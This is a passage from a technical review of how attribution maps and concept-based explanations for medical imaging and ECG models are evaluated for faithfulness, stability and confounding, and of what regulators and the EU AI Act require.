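The second premise fails if the attribution method highlights the same anatomy whatever the model has learned. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a separate text generator trained to imitate explanations written by people. Its output will sound right, but it need not reflect the reasons behind the model's decision. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that prior knowledge is independent of the model, so an explanation's agreement with that knowledge gives no useful information about how the model works internally.

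If a map has already passed tests with known answers, its agreement with prior knowledge helps to show what this particular model learned. But looking at the map cannot establish that it is faithful, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also stresses.

Even the third premise is less secure when the literature has the same biases as the dataset. The ADNI participants in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 15 to 16 years of education. The meta-analysis used other people's scans, but if those people were also mostly well-educated research volunteers, the agreement may not extend to ordinary patients. The comparison can also be circular. If doctors diagnosed some patients partly because their scans showed a small hippocampus, both the literature and the network will overstate the link between the hippocampus and Alzheimer's. Patients whose diagnosis was confirmed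 by autopsy would provide a more independent comparison.

How much a match should count depends on how likely it would be if the model did not use the disease:

$$\frac{P(\text{uses}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{doesn't}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{uses})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{doesn't})}\times\frac{P(\text{uses})}{P(\text{doesn't})}$$

Suppose a network that uses the disease would produce a map that agrees with medical knowledge 90% of the time, and one that uses age would do so 85% of the time. If both were equally likely beforehand, agreement raises the probability that the network uses the disease from 50% to only 51%. If matching the groups for age and testing the method have reduced the 85% to 10%, agreement raises that probability to 90%. Most of the comparison's value as evidence therefore depends on doing these checks first.

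### When the map looks wrong

An implausible map can mean that the network has found something new, that it uses a shortcut or a suppressor variable, or that the attribution method is faulty. The map looks the same in each case, but the following tests can help to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Does a realistic edit of the region change the output? | Is the region associated with the disease? | Does the association survive matching and a new hospital? |
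|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty attribution method | No | Either | Either |
| Suppressor variable | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| New finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The edit comes first because there is no point looking for a biological reason if the network doesn't respond to the region. A network may fail to respond because another region carries the same information, so the team should edit likely substitutes (such as the left and right hippocampus) together as well as separately. The test for association uses the patients' measurements without the model. A region that affects the output but has no association of its own is probably a suppressor or part of an interaction.

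The last column can also make a shortcut look like a new finding, because some shortcuts exist at both hospitals. DeGrave found this with sex and the patient's position in COVID-19 data. Before calling a region a new finding, a team should therefore predict a measurement it has not yet examined, then collect that measurement in new patients.

The cerebellum in the brain-age study is a good candidate for this procedure because it mattered more than the researchers expected. Cerebellar volume was correlated with relevance, which makes a random artifact less likely. Researchers could next edit the cerebellum in a sample of scans to see whether the predicted age changes, then test whether the cerebellum's link with age holds on other scanners. The second test is useful because the cerebellum lies near the lower edge of a brain scan, where image quality may vary with the scanner.

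An expected region can also be missing from the map, as the perivascular spaces were. These spaces are tiny, so the networks may have ignored them or the maps may have been too coarse to show them. Editing the spaces in the input images could show which was the case.

### Do plausible maps go with correct predictions?

A doctor might accept the AI's answer when its explanation map looks plausible and doubt it otherwise. This works only if correct predictions tend to have more plausible maps than wrong ones.

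Jin and colleagues tested this on the brain tumour scans. They replaced the doctors' ratings with a calculated score, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), because nobody could rate every map by hand:

$$\mathrm{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \phi_m\,s_m}{\sum_m \phi_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of the map on MRI sequence $m$ that lies inside the tumour outline, and $\phi_m$ is how much the tumour area on that sequence contributes to the network's accuracy. If two sequences have contributions of 0.5 and 0.1 and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, MSFI is 0.70. The score had a correlation of 0.43 with the doctors' ratings, so it is only a rough substitute for them.

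The average MSFI ranged from 0.04 for Grad-CAM to 0.54 for DeepLift. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores differed significantly between correct and wrong predictions, but they overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told correct predictions from wrong ones by looking at the maps. The extended version of the evaluation also found that tumour grade distorted the comparison, because maps of high-grade tumours scored higher with every method. In separate analyses of each predicted grade, only the maps from occlusion and feature ablation still scored significantly higher for correct predictions, and only for high-grade tumours.

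Jin and colleagues then generated artificial tumours where they knew which sequence the network relied on. DeepLift, the most plausible method on real scans, scored just 0.22, and no method averaged above 0.5.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade tumours on 25 scans. The neurosurgeons answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after also seeing a SmoothGrad map. Their average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's answer and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The AI alone was right on 88.0% of the scans. The researchers show four of the maps. Those for two correct predictions had average plausibility ratings of 7.3 and 3.1, and those for two wrong predictions had 6.7 and 4.1,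 though the researchers raise a question about the true grade of the tumour in the 6.7 case. They selected the four cases as contrasts, so the examples don't show how common such maps are.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reanalyses these data. When the neurosurgeons' final answer agreed with the AI's, they had given the map an average rating of 6.45, compared with 3.82 when it disagreed. The difference remained after adjusting for how easy each scan was, and the paper interprets this as evidence that plausible maps lead doctors to accept the AI's answer. But agreeing with the AI could also have raised the ratings, because the neurosurgeons knew its answer before they rated the map, and someone who already agrees with an answer may judge its explanation more kindly.

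If doctors do respond to plausibility, simple arithmetic shows when this helps. Let $A$ be the AI's accuracy and $H$ the doctor's, and let the doctor accept the AI's answer with probability $a$ when it is right and $b$ when it is wrong. If the doctor otherwise relies on their own judgment, and is equally accurate on the scans that the AI gets right and wrong, the team's accuracy is

$$T=A\,a+\big[A(1-a)+(1-A)(1-b)\big]H$$

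In the study, the AI's accuracy was 0.88 and the doctor's was 0.825. If the map is equally convincing for right and wrong answers, and the doctor accepts 70% of each ($a=b=0.7$), the team reaches 86%, which is worse than the AI alone. If the doctor accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the team reaches 91%. Making every map more convincing raises both $a$ and $b$, which only brings the team's accuracy closer to the AI's.

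Choosing a method by plausibility carries a related danger. Across the 16 methods in the reanalysis, those with more plausible maps on average also produced more misleading explanations, meaning plausible maps for predictions that were probably wrong. This follows partly from the definition, because a method that scores higher on all scans will usually score higher on the scans the AI gets wrong too. Still, a developer who picks the most convincing method will also make the AI's mistakes more convincing.

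### Why plausibility still matters

Plausibility still matters in clinical work because doctors will judge a map by their medical knowledge whether or not the developer wants them to. Jin and colleagues saw neurosurgeons assume that the maps were completely faithful, then accept or reject the AI's suggestion according to how sensible the map looked. A faithful map is therefore of little use to doctors if they can't relate it to a diagnosis. An unfaithful map that looks right is worse because it can deceive people about how the model works, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns.

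Checking plausibility can also reveal gross errors faster than retraining or significance testing. If a pneumonia map highlights the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist can see within seconds that something needs investigating. But a map that highlights the lungs doesn't prove the model is sound, since it may be using a shortcut there too.

The order of the checks determines whether these benefits outweigh the risk. *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* describes a 2026 framework from the *American Journal of Roentgenology* that first checks technical robustness and then matches the explanation to the clinical task. It warns that persuasive explanations can undermine safe use if they fail sanity checks.

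*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* rejects plausibility as a goal but accepts it as an intermediate measurement. A developer can calculate how strongly plausibility correlates with correct predictions, and choose a faithful method with a high correlation. For the 16 methods on the brain tumour task, the correlations were around 0.3 to 0.4, which is too low for a doctor to rely on plausibility in a single case.

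The paper also suggests showing doctors the second most likely diagnosis along with its own map. If the maps for a high-grade and a low-grade tumour look equally convincing, the doctor can see that the maps give no reason to prefer either grade.

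## A worked case: explaining an atrial fibrillation detector

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting in rhythm, and the heartbeat becomes irregular. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect AF and tested which clinical concepts affect its output. This is a small study by one research group, but the paper gives the result for every concept and every retrained network, so readers can check the findings themselves.

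The data come from PhysioNet's *Long Term AF Database* (2008), a public collection of 84 ECG recordings, most 24 to 25 hours long. Software labelled the heartbeats and rhythm changes, and technicians checked the labels by hand. Jennah and colleagues cut the recordings into 10-second windows and trained a small convolutional network, AFNet, to classify each window as AF or non-AF. AFNet reached an AUROC of 0.976 on patients whose recordings were not used in training.

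The researchers defined three concepts from the labels in the database:

- **irregular timing**, how much the spacing between heartbeats varies
- **ectopic beats**, the proportion of abnormal beats
- **rhythm change**, how close in time the window is to a switch from one rhythm to another

They tested each concept at an early, a middle and a final layer of the network, which makes nine combinations.

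### How a concept becomes a score

An attribution map can mark part of an ECG, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to the spacing of the beats there or to their shape. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which can be used to test whether a network responds to a named concept.

1. Collect windows that show the concept, such as very irregular timing, and comparison windows.
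2. Run them through the network and record the activations at one layer, which form a list of numbers for each window.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept.
4. For each test window $x$, calculate whether a small step along $v$ would raise the AF score. With $a(x)$ for the activations and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the AF score, this is

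$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

5. Report the share of test windows for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors").
6. Repeat with other windows, and compare the scores with those of vectors trained on meaningless labels.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$. If the gradients for three windows are $(1,-0.5)$, $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and $(-1,\,0.5)$, then $S$ is 0.5, 0.22 and −0.5. Two of the three values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67.

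The score does not depend on the size of $S$, so a score of 1 could mean that the concept strongly affects every prediction or that it hardly affects any.

Counting only signs also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of a vector trained with $N$ random comparison examples falls roughly as $1/N$. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, because $S$ values near zero keep changing sign. A user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in the next. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose replacing each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $S$ across choices of examples. An $S$ of $0.1\,\tau$ then counts as 0.54, which is nearly neutral, and an $S$ of $3\,\tau$ counts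 as 0.999.

The vector may also point in the wrong direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that linear classifiers pick up signals unrelated to the concept because these signals help separate the examples. This is the same suppressor problem, but inside the network. Suppose two neurons behave like the measurements in Example A, with the concept in place of the disease. The classifier's vector is $(1,-1.01)$, while the difference between the average activations with and without the concept is $(2,\,0)$. For a gradient of $(0.5,\,1)$, the first vector gives $S=-0.51$ and the second gives $S=+1$. The sign of the explanation therefore depends on how the researcher computes the vector. Jennah and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier, so recomputing their results with differences between averages would be a useful and easy check.

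### Check one: significance

Jennah and colleagues built each vector 200 times, each time drawing up to 300 windows with the concept and up to 300 comparison windows. They used a permutation test to compare the resulting TCAV scores with those of vectors trained on random labels, and corrected the nine p-values to control the false discovery rate. Eight of the nine associations were significant, all except ectopic beats at the final layer.

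These p-values show that the choice of windows is unlikely to explain the difference between the real and random vectors in this one network. They can't show that another network would give the same result or that the finding holds for other patients. Treating the 200 trials as 200 independent networks would be false replication, as Jennah and colleagues point out. More trials could make the p-values smaller but wouldn't add networks or patients.

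The direction of the association depended on the layer. Irregular timing and ectopic beats were both positively associated with AF at the early layer and negatively at the middle layer. Rhythm change was positively associated with AF at the early and middle layers and negatively at the final one. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found similar contradictions elsewhere, in *Explaining Explainability*. In a melanoma detector, a ruler in the photograph seemed to count in favour of cancer at one layer and against it at another. The linear classifiers for the two layers were almost equally accurate, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. A claim such as "the network treats ectopic beats as evidence of AF" therefore needs to name the layer.

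### Check two: confounding

Heartbeats are more irregular during AF, so a vector for irregular timing may simply separate AF windows from the others. To rule this out, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt all the vectors using only non-AF windows. Six of the nine results kept their direction and stayed significant. The other three changed:

- Irregular timing at the final layer went from negative to positive.
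- Ectopic beats at the final layer went from not significant to positive.
- Rhythm change at the middle layer went from positive to not significant.

A change doesn't prove that the original result was due to confounding, because the new vectors also come from a different set of examples, which can itself alter them. For instance, when Nicolson and colleagues used images without visible blood vessels as the comparison set in the melanoma network, the vectors for regular and irregular vessels became similar, although the two concepts have opposite meanings. This probably happened because both vectors shared the same comparison images. Jennah and colleagues sensibly treat their three changes as a reason for further testing and don't declare either version correct.

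The check removes only the AF label and doesn't control for differences between patients, recording conditions or other clinical variables. Differences between patients are a particular problem for rhythm change. In PhysioNet's table of rhythms, recording 00 has 18.5 hours of normal rhythm in 5 stretches averaging 3.7 hours, while recording 01 has 3.6 hours in 457 stretches averaging 29 seconds. Normal windows near a rhythm change will therefore come mostly from patients like the second, and those far from a change mostly from patients like the first. A vector trained to separate near windows from far ones could end up separating patients by the shape of their heartbeats. Taking equal numbers of near and far windows from each patient would prevent this.

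### Check three: retraining

The researchers then trained AFNet four more times with the same data split, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data. They repeated the analysis on each network using non-AF windows. In the table, + and − show the direction of the association, and parentheses mark non-significant results. Seed 42 is the original network.

| Concept | Layer | 42 | 123 | 7 | 999 | 2024 | Label in the paper |
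|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | + | + | + | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | + | + | (+) | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | (−) | + | (−) | + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | + | + | + | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | + | + | + | Reversal |
| Ectopic beats | Final | + | (−) | + | + | + | Inconclusive |
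| Rhythm change | Early | + | − | − | − | + | Reversal |
| Rhythm change | Middle | (−) | − | − | − | − | Replicates |
| Rhythm change | Final | − | (+) | − | + | + | Reversal |

Jennah and colleagues count a result as replicating only if it is significant and has the same direction in all five networks. They count it as a reversal if it is significant in the original network and significant in the opposite direction in at least one other, and they treat all other results as inconclusive.

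By these rules, the table misclassifies rhythm change at the middle layer, which should count as inconclusive because it was not significant in the original network. The correct totals are two replications, four reversals and three inconclusive results, whereas the paper reports three, four and two. Two combinations, ectopic beats at the middle layer and rhythm change at the early layer, would still count as reversals if the rule required three dissenting networks. The paper implies that only one would.

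Neither mistake undermines the main finding, that a result can be significant and pass a confounder check but still reverse after retraining. For example, the result for rhythm change at the final layer was significantly negative in the original network, with and without the AF windows, but significantly positive in two of the retrained networks.

Across the five networks, 39 of the 45 results were significant, so significance did little to distinguish stable associations from unstable ones. The paper does not report the accuracy of the four retrained networks. If one of them detected AF poorly, its disagreement would matter less.

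### How much agreement chance would produce

If the directions were coin flips, all five networks would agree with a probability of

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=\tfrac1{16}$$

If the nine combinations were independent, the probability of at least one unanimous result by chance would be about 44%, and of three or more only about 1.5%. The table has three if we ignore significance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole table.

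However, the combinations are not independent. Irregular timing and ectopic beats have the same direction in 14 of the 15 comparable cases (five networks with three layers each), including cases where both reverse. An ectopic beat usually comes early and disturbs the spacing, so the two vectors may largely represent the same thing. If we count these concepts as one, the table has six combinations, two of them unanimous. Two or more unanimous results would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

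For a single combination, even perfect agreement among five networks gives a p-value of 1/16, or 0.06. Perfect agreement among six would give 0.03, and perfect agreement among nine would be enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for nine combinations.

The reversal label also needs careful interpretation, because one network with the opposite sign is enough to trigger it. Suppose a concept has a positive effect in 80% of all networks that training could produce. If every result is significant, a set of five networks will contain both signs about two thirds of the time. The full row of signs is therefore more informative than the label.

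*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses a tool that learns its own concepts from a network predicting deaths in hospital. The study retrains the tool with different seeds and compares the matched concepts with randomly chosen ones as a chance baseline. This is good practice, but the network stays the same, so the test can't detect the kind of reversal that Jennah and colleagues found.

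### What the results support

A careful author could write this about irregular timing: "In five AFNet networks trained on these recordings, moving the early activations towards irregular timing raised the AF score more often than moving them in random directions did." This result agrees with medical knowledge, since irregular timing is a defining feature of AF. The results at the middle and final layers don't support a claim about direction.

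The early result for ectopic beats is equally consistent, but it isn't yet a separate finding, because the vector for ectopic beats may be similar to the one for irregular timing. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this problem with artificial images in which only triangles were red. Their network had to find striped triangles, and the concept "red" got a high TCAV score. The network made no errors on the test set's striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably wasn't using red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. Jennah and colleagues could check for the same problem by measuring the angle between their vectors for irregular timing and ectopic beats.

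The distinction matters clinically because people without AF can have many ectopic beats. If the network treats these beats as evidence of AF, it may raise false alarms. Comparing the false alarm rate in non-AF windows that have many ectopic beats with the rate in those that have few would test this without concept vectors.

The results for rhythm change do not support any claim about what the network has learned. Four networks gave a significantly negative result at the middle layer, which is worth following up, but the vector may reflect differences between patients. The meaning of the sign is also uncertain, because the paper defines the concept as proximity to a rhythm change but calls it "distance to rhythm change" in the tables. A negative result could therefore mean that the network rates windows near a change as less like AF, or as more like AF.

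### Checks that are still missing

The study has no task with a known answer. Kim and colleagues built one from photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image. They trained four networks on captions of varying reliability, then tested them on photographs without captions to find out which networks had relied on the text. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of that test. When 50 people used attribution maps to answer the same question, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

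An ECG version could use artificial recordings in which only the spacing of the beats determines the label. Some recordings would contain abnormally shaped (ectopic) beats that arrive on time. A reliable explanation method should give a high score to irregular timing and a neutral one to the ectopic beats. Researchers could also edit real recordings by shifting normal beats until their spacing is irregular, and check whether the predicted probability of AF rises.

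Jennah and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM and SHAP, but this comparison can't confirm the concept results because, as they acknowledge, it doesn't test whether a concept raises or lowers the AF score. They correlated the overall size of each method's scores with irregular timing and with ectopic beats, using windows that the network had correctly classified as AF. All four correlations were close to zero. The largest was 0.053, and the only significant one, 0.038, accounts for about 0.1% of the variation.

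All five networks share one architecture. *Fusion of automatically learned rhythm and morphology features matches diagnostic criteria* describes a different one, which combines a long-term and a short-term model and detects AF with 96.3% accuracy in 1,521 ECGs. Testing the same concepts on it would show whether the early-layer results are specific to AFNet.

The networks also need testing on independent data. PhysioNet's *SHDB-AF*, with day-long recordings from 100 Japanese patients, would be a reasonable choice. But everyone in both databases has AF at least some of the time, so a full test should also include people who have never had it.

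### When the checks disagree

| Results of the checks | What to conclude |
|---|---|
| Significant, but the direction changes after retraining | The result describes one network. Make no general claim about the architecture or the disease. |
| Same direction in every network, but not always significant | The result is promising. Train more networks before drawing a conclusion. |
| Stable, but it disappears when a confounder is controlled | All the networks may have learned the same shortcut. Test the confounder directly. |
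| Stable and significant, but the method fails on a task with a known answer | The method may produce the pattern by itself. Use another method. |
| Medically plausible, but unstable | Plausibility doesn't make up for the instability. Report the results for every network. |
| Passes the other checks, but medically implausible | Edit the input to confirm that the network uses the feature, then look for the association in new patients. |

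## What regulators and guidelines ask for and what studies report

A team that submits a medical AI explanation to a journal, hospital or regulator has no agreed standard to follow. One proposal is *Evaluating Explainability*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in January 2026. According to its disclaimer, the paper gives the researchers' views, not FDA policy, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

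### The FDA researchers' four criteria

The researchers recommend evaluating an explanation method in this order.

| Criterion | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the map stay similar when the image changes slightly? | Add noise or rotate the image, then compare the maps |
| Plausibility | Does the map agree with expert knowledge? | Calculate its overlap with expert outlines |
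| Fidelity | Does the map reflect how the model works? | Randomize the weights, remove highlighted features, or explain a transparent model such as a decision tree |
| Usefulness | Does the map help the user? | Compare clinicians' accuracy or speed with and without it |

Developers can check the first three criteria on existing data. Only methods that pass all three go on to a study with clinicians, which saves their time. The paper also includes a scorecard for reporting the results, the software version, the intended user and task, and known cases in which the method fails.

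The researchers' worked example used 150 simulated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion in a known place. The network had learned to detect lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breasts, with a perfect AUROC of 1. The test lesions had a radius of only 5 mm, so that the network would make some mistakes. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern from the network's feature maps, and Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and records how the output changes.

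The consistency test varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, in one example by 50 degrees. The network's accuracy remained stable, but the similarity between the maps fluctuated noticeably. Simulated images are valuable here because exposing patients to several radiation doses just to test a map would be unethical. In the plausibility test, Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM.

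To test fidelity, the researchers randomized layers of the network and separately masked the area that each map scored highest. Masking Ablation CAM's area made the network less accurate, whereas masking Eigen CAM's area did not. This is reasonable evidence that Ablation CAM found areas the network needs. In one illustration, masking the highest-scoring area changed the map a lot but left the prediction unchanged. *Evaluating Explainability* counts this as a sign of high fidelity, which is less convincing, because in a deletion test an unchanged prediction suggests that the network did not need that area.

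The example has only 75 lesions and one network, so it demonstrates the procedure but doesn't establish which method is better. The researchers did not test usefulness. They set no pass thresholds because they think each application needs its own.

### The Clinical XAI Guidelines

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, propose five criteria, based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons:

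1. **Understandability:** clinicians can understand the explanation without technical knowledge.
2. **Clinical relevance:** it fits the way clinicians reason about a case.
3. **Truthfulness:** it reflects how the model reached its decision.
4. **Informative plausibility:** it looks plausible when the model is right and implausible when the model is wrong.
5. **Computational efficiency:** it arrives quickly enough for the clinical task.

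None of the 16 methods in their brain tumour evaluation met the criteria for truthfulness and informative plausibility.

Jin and colleagues require truthfulness before plausibility, while the FDA researchers check plausibility before fidelity. The order matters in an example from the FDA researchers, in which a classifier recognizes sick patients by information printed in the background of the image and a map faithfully highlights that information. The map would score low on plausibility, so it could fail before anyone tested its fidelity, even though it reveals a serious fault in the model. Testing truthfulness first avoids this problem.

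The next table compares both proposals with the checks described in the earlier sections.

| Check | *Evaluating Explainability* | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known answers | Yes, as one way to test fidelity | Yes, as one way to test truthfulness |
| Retraining with other seeds | No | No |
| Confounders | No | Only whether implausible maps help users notice biased predictions |
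| Statistical significance of the map | No | No, only of the link between plausibility and the quality of predictions |
| Medical knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Measured effect on clinicians' decisions | Yes | No, though clinicians help to choose the type of explanation |

A manufacturer that sells one fixed network can reasonably argue that its customers don't need to know what other training seeds would produce, as long as the map only has to show what this network relies on. That argument fails if the manufacturer presents the highlighted area as a sign of the disease or retrains the network for an update. Failing to check for confounders is harder to defend, because a map can be consistent, plausible, faithful and persuasive while the model uses age instead of the disease.

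### What the law requires

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), the principles call for manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, where appropriate, information about how the model works. The principles are not binding, so they don't oblige anyone to validate an explanation. Adding an explanation doesn't exempt software that analyses medical images from FDA oversight.

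Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for "deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, lists explainability techniques as one way to help meet this requirement. An attribution map may therefore help a manufacturer comply, but Article 13 doesn't require one or set a test for its faithfulness.

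Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is very different from explaining which pixels affected a score. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, whereas medical devices fall under Annex I. *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* points out that Annex III may include AI used in health-related public services, so the right could still matter in healthcare. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. AlgoSoc, a research programme, takes this to mean mainly the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

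The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. One stated reason for the amendment is the late preparation of technical standards.

Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so the article seems to have applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear what the right in Article 86 covers before December 2027.

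The amendment lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would revise the medical device rules themselves (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*).

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires anyone to show that an explanation is faithful, stable or free of confounding, so a company could meet these transparency requirements and still supply a misleading explanation.

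### How often studies evaluate their explanations

Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, report that 10 of 124 papers on explainable medical imaging published from 2019 to 2024, or 8%, used human-centred validation, in which people judge or use the explanations. However, the review's yearly counts (7, 10, 16, 24, 28 and 25) add up to 110 papers, which would make the share 9%.

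The number 10 is a bigger problem, because Fayaz and colleagues elsewhere describe 10 studies as having evaluated explanations with defined metrics, and their table lists only two of these as user evaluations. Most of the others used techniques such as masking or inspecting attention maps. If the table is right, human-centred validation appeared in 2 of 124 papers, or 1.6%. Yet they also state that none of the studies used formal metrics. Their search was limited to computer science, so it may have missed user studies in medical journals. The 8% figure is therefore too unreliable for any argument that needs a precise rate.

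Other reviews suggest that researchers often show explanations to experts but rarely test whether the explanations are faithful. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, 104 of 193 studies based their validation mainly on expert feedback. Another 10 used metrics, but most of those metrics measured the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations. Of the 61 studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, 28 had clinicians or other experts review the explanations and 8 used a quantitative evaluation, but none of those 8 formally tested faithfulness.

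*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites an older review with an even lower rate. Of 490 radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021, 179 used explanations, and only one of those formally measured the quality of its explanations. These reviews cover different fields and define evaluation differently, so the rates don't show a trend over time. In all of them, though, expert opinion is far more common than evidence about the model.

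### Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A useful trial compares clinicians who see the AI's answer and an explanation with clinicians who see only the answer. Comparing the first group with clinicians who have no AI would not separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the answer. In the study of 35 neurosurgeons described in the section on medical knowledge, most of the improvement came from the AI's answer rather than the map.

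The trial should also report separate results for cases that the AI gets right and wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, the overall effect is

$$0.8\times3-0.2\times10=+0.4$$

percentage points. At a hospital where the AI is right in only 70% of cases, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. A single average from the first hospital would hide this risk.

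In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians diagnosed written cases of hospitalized patients. *Evaluating Explainability* cites the study as evidence that biased AI explanations can reduce diagnostic accuracy. It also cites an experiment in which radiologists performed worse when researchers deliberately showed them incorrect computer marks. That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation, because a mark is part of the AI's answer.

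There is still little evidence that explanations help. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, found that studies using SHAP, LIME or similar methods generally did not test whether the explanations changed clinicians' decisions or improved accuracy. Two studies in the review compared a model with clinicians or expert judgment, but neither used an explicit explanation method. One reason for the gap is that realistic evaluations with medical experts take considerable resources. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, notes that researchers often recruit laypeople or simplify the task because of this.

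Measures such as trust and preference can't fill this gap, because a clinician may trust a convincing map of a wrong prediction. An explanation's appearance can also affect the result. In a non-medical experiment cited by the FDA researchers, people took 140% longer to answer questions with one type of structured explanation than with heatmaps. Adding interactive arrows cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

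### Reliability information or explanations

Some researchers doubt that doctors need explanations at all. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) argues that doctors mainly need help judging how far to rely on each piece of AI advice. It recommends giving them calibrated confidence scores, alerts when a patient is unlike those in the training data, and relevant reference cases. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of patients with a score of 80% have the disease.

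This advice fits the decision a doctor has to make, because a good confidence score shows how often the network is wrong about similar patients, and a heatmap highlighting the hippocampus doesn't. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, add that many people want causal explanations, which current methods often can't provide. However, Cabitza and Parimbelli present an argument, not a trial, so the effect of reliability information on clinicians also needs testing.

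Reliability information can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In the example from the section on confounders, 80% of X-rays from hospital A and 20% of those from hospital B show the disease. A model that recognizes only the hospital could score every patient at A at 80% and every patient at B at 20%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, although the model can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones at the same hospital. An attribution map that highlights the hospital's marker on the X-ray could be a developer's first sign of the shortcut.

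This is the best case for keeping explanations as an audit tool. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* considers them crucial for auditing the opaque models now in clinical use, although it prefers models that are interpretable by design when these perform equally well. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also defend the field against critics who question the methods' reliability. An auditor can tolerate some misleading maps because each one only suggests a test, such as replacing the marker, but a doctor with a patient waiting has no time to run it. It therefore makes sense to show doctors reliability information by default, and a map only if a trial has found that it helps.

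### A reporting checklist

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, recommends deciding on the claim in advance, reporting how explanations fail and testing whether they improve decisions. The checklist below combines this advice with the checks from the earlier sections, which are listed in the left column. A team that skips a check should explain why and narrow its claim accordingly.

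| Section or subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the explanation is about the model or the disease | The claim in one sentence, the intended user, and the exact output that the map explains |
| Testing the attribution method on tasks with known answers | The task, its similarity to the clinical one, and how often the method missed the right area or marked a wrong one |
| Retraining the model and comparing the explanations | The number of models, the range of their accuracies, and the agreement between their maps compared with a baseline |
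| Changing the attribution method, its settings and the software | All settings and software versions, and the results of a second method, even if they conflict |
| Finding and controlling confounders | The confounders on record, how the team controlled them, the results for each site, and any dependence that remains |
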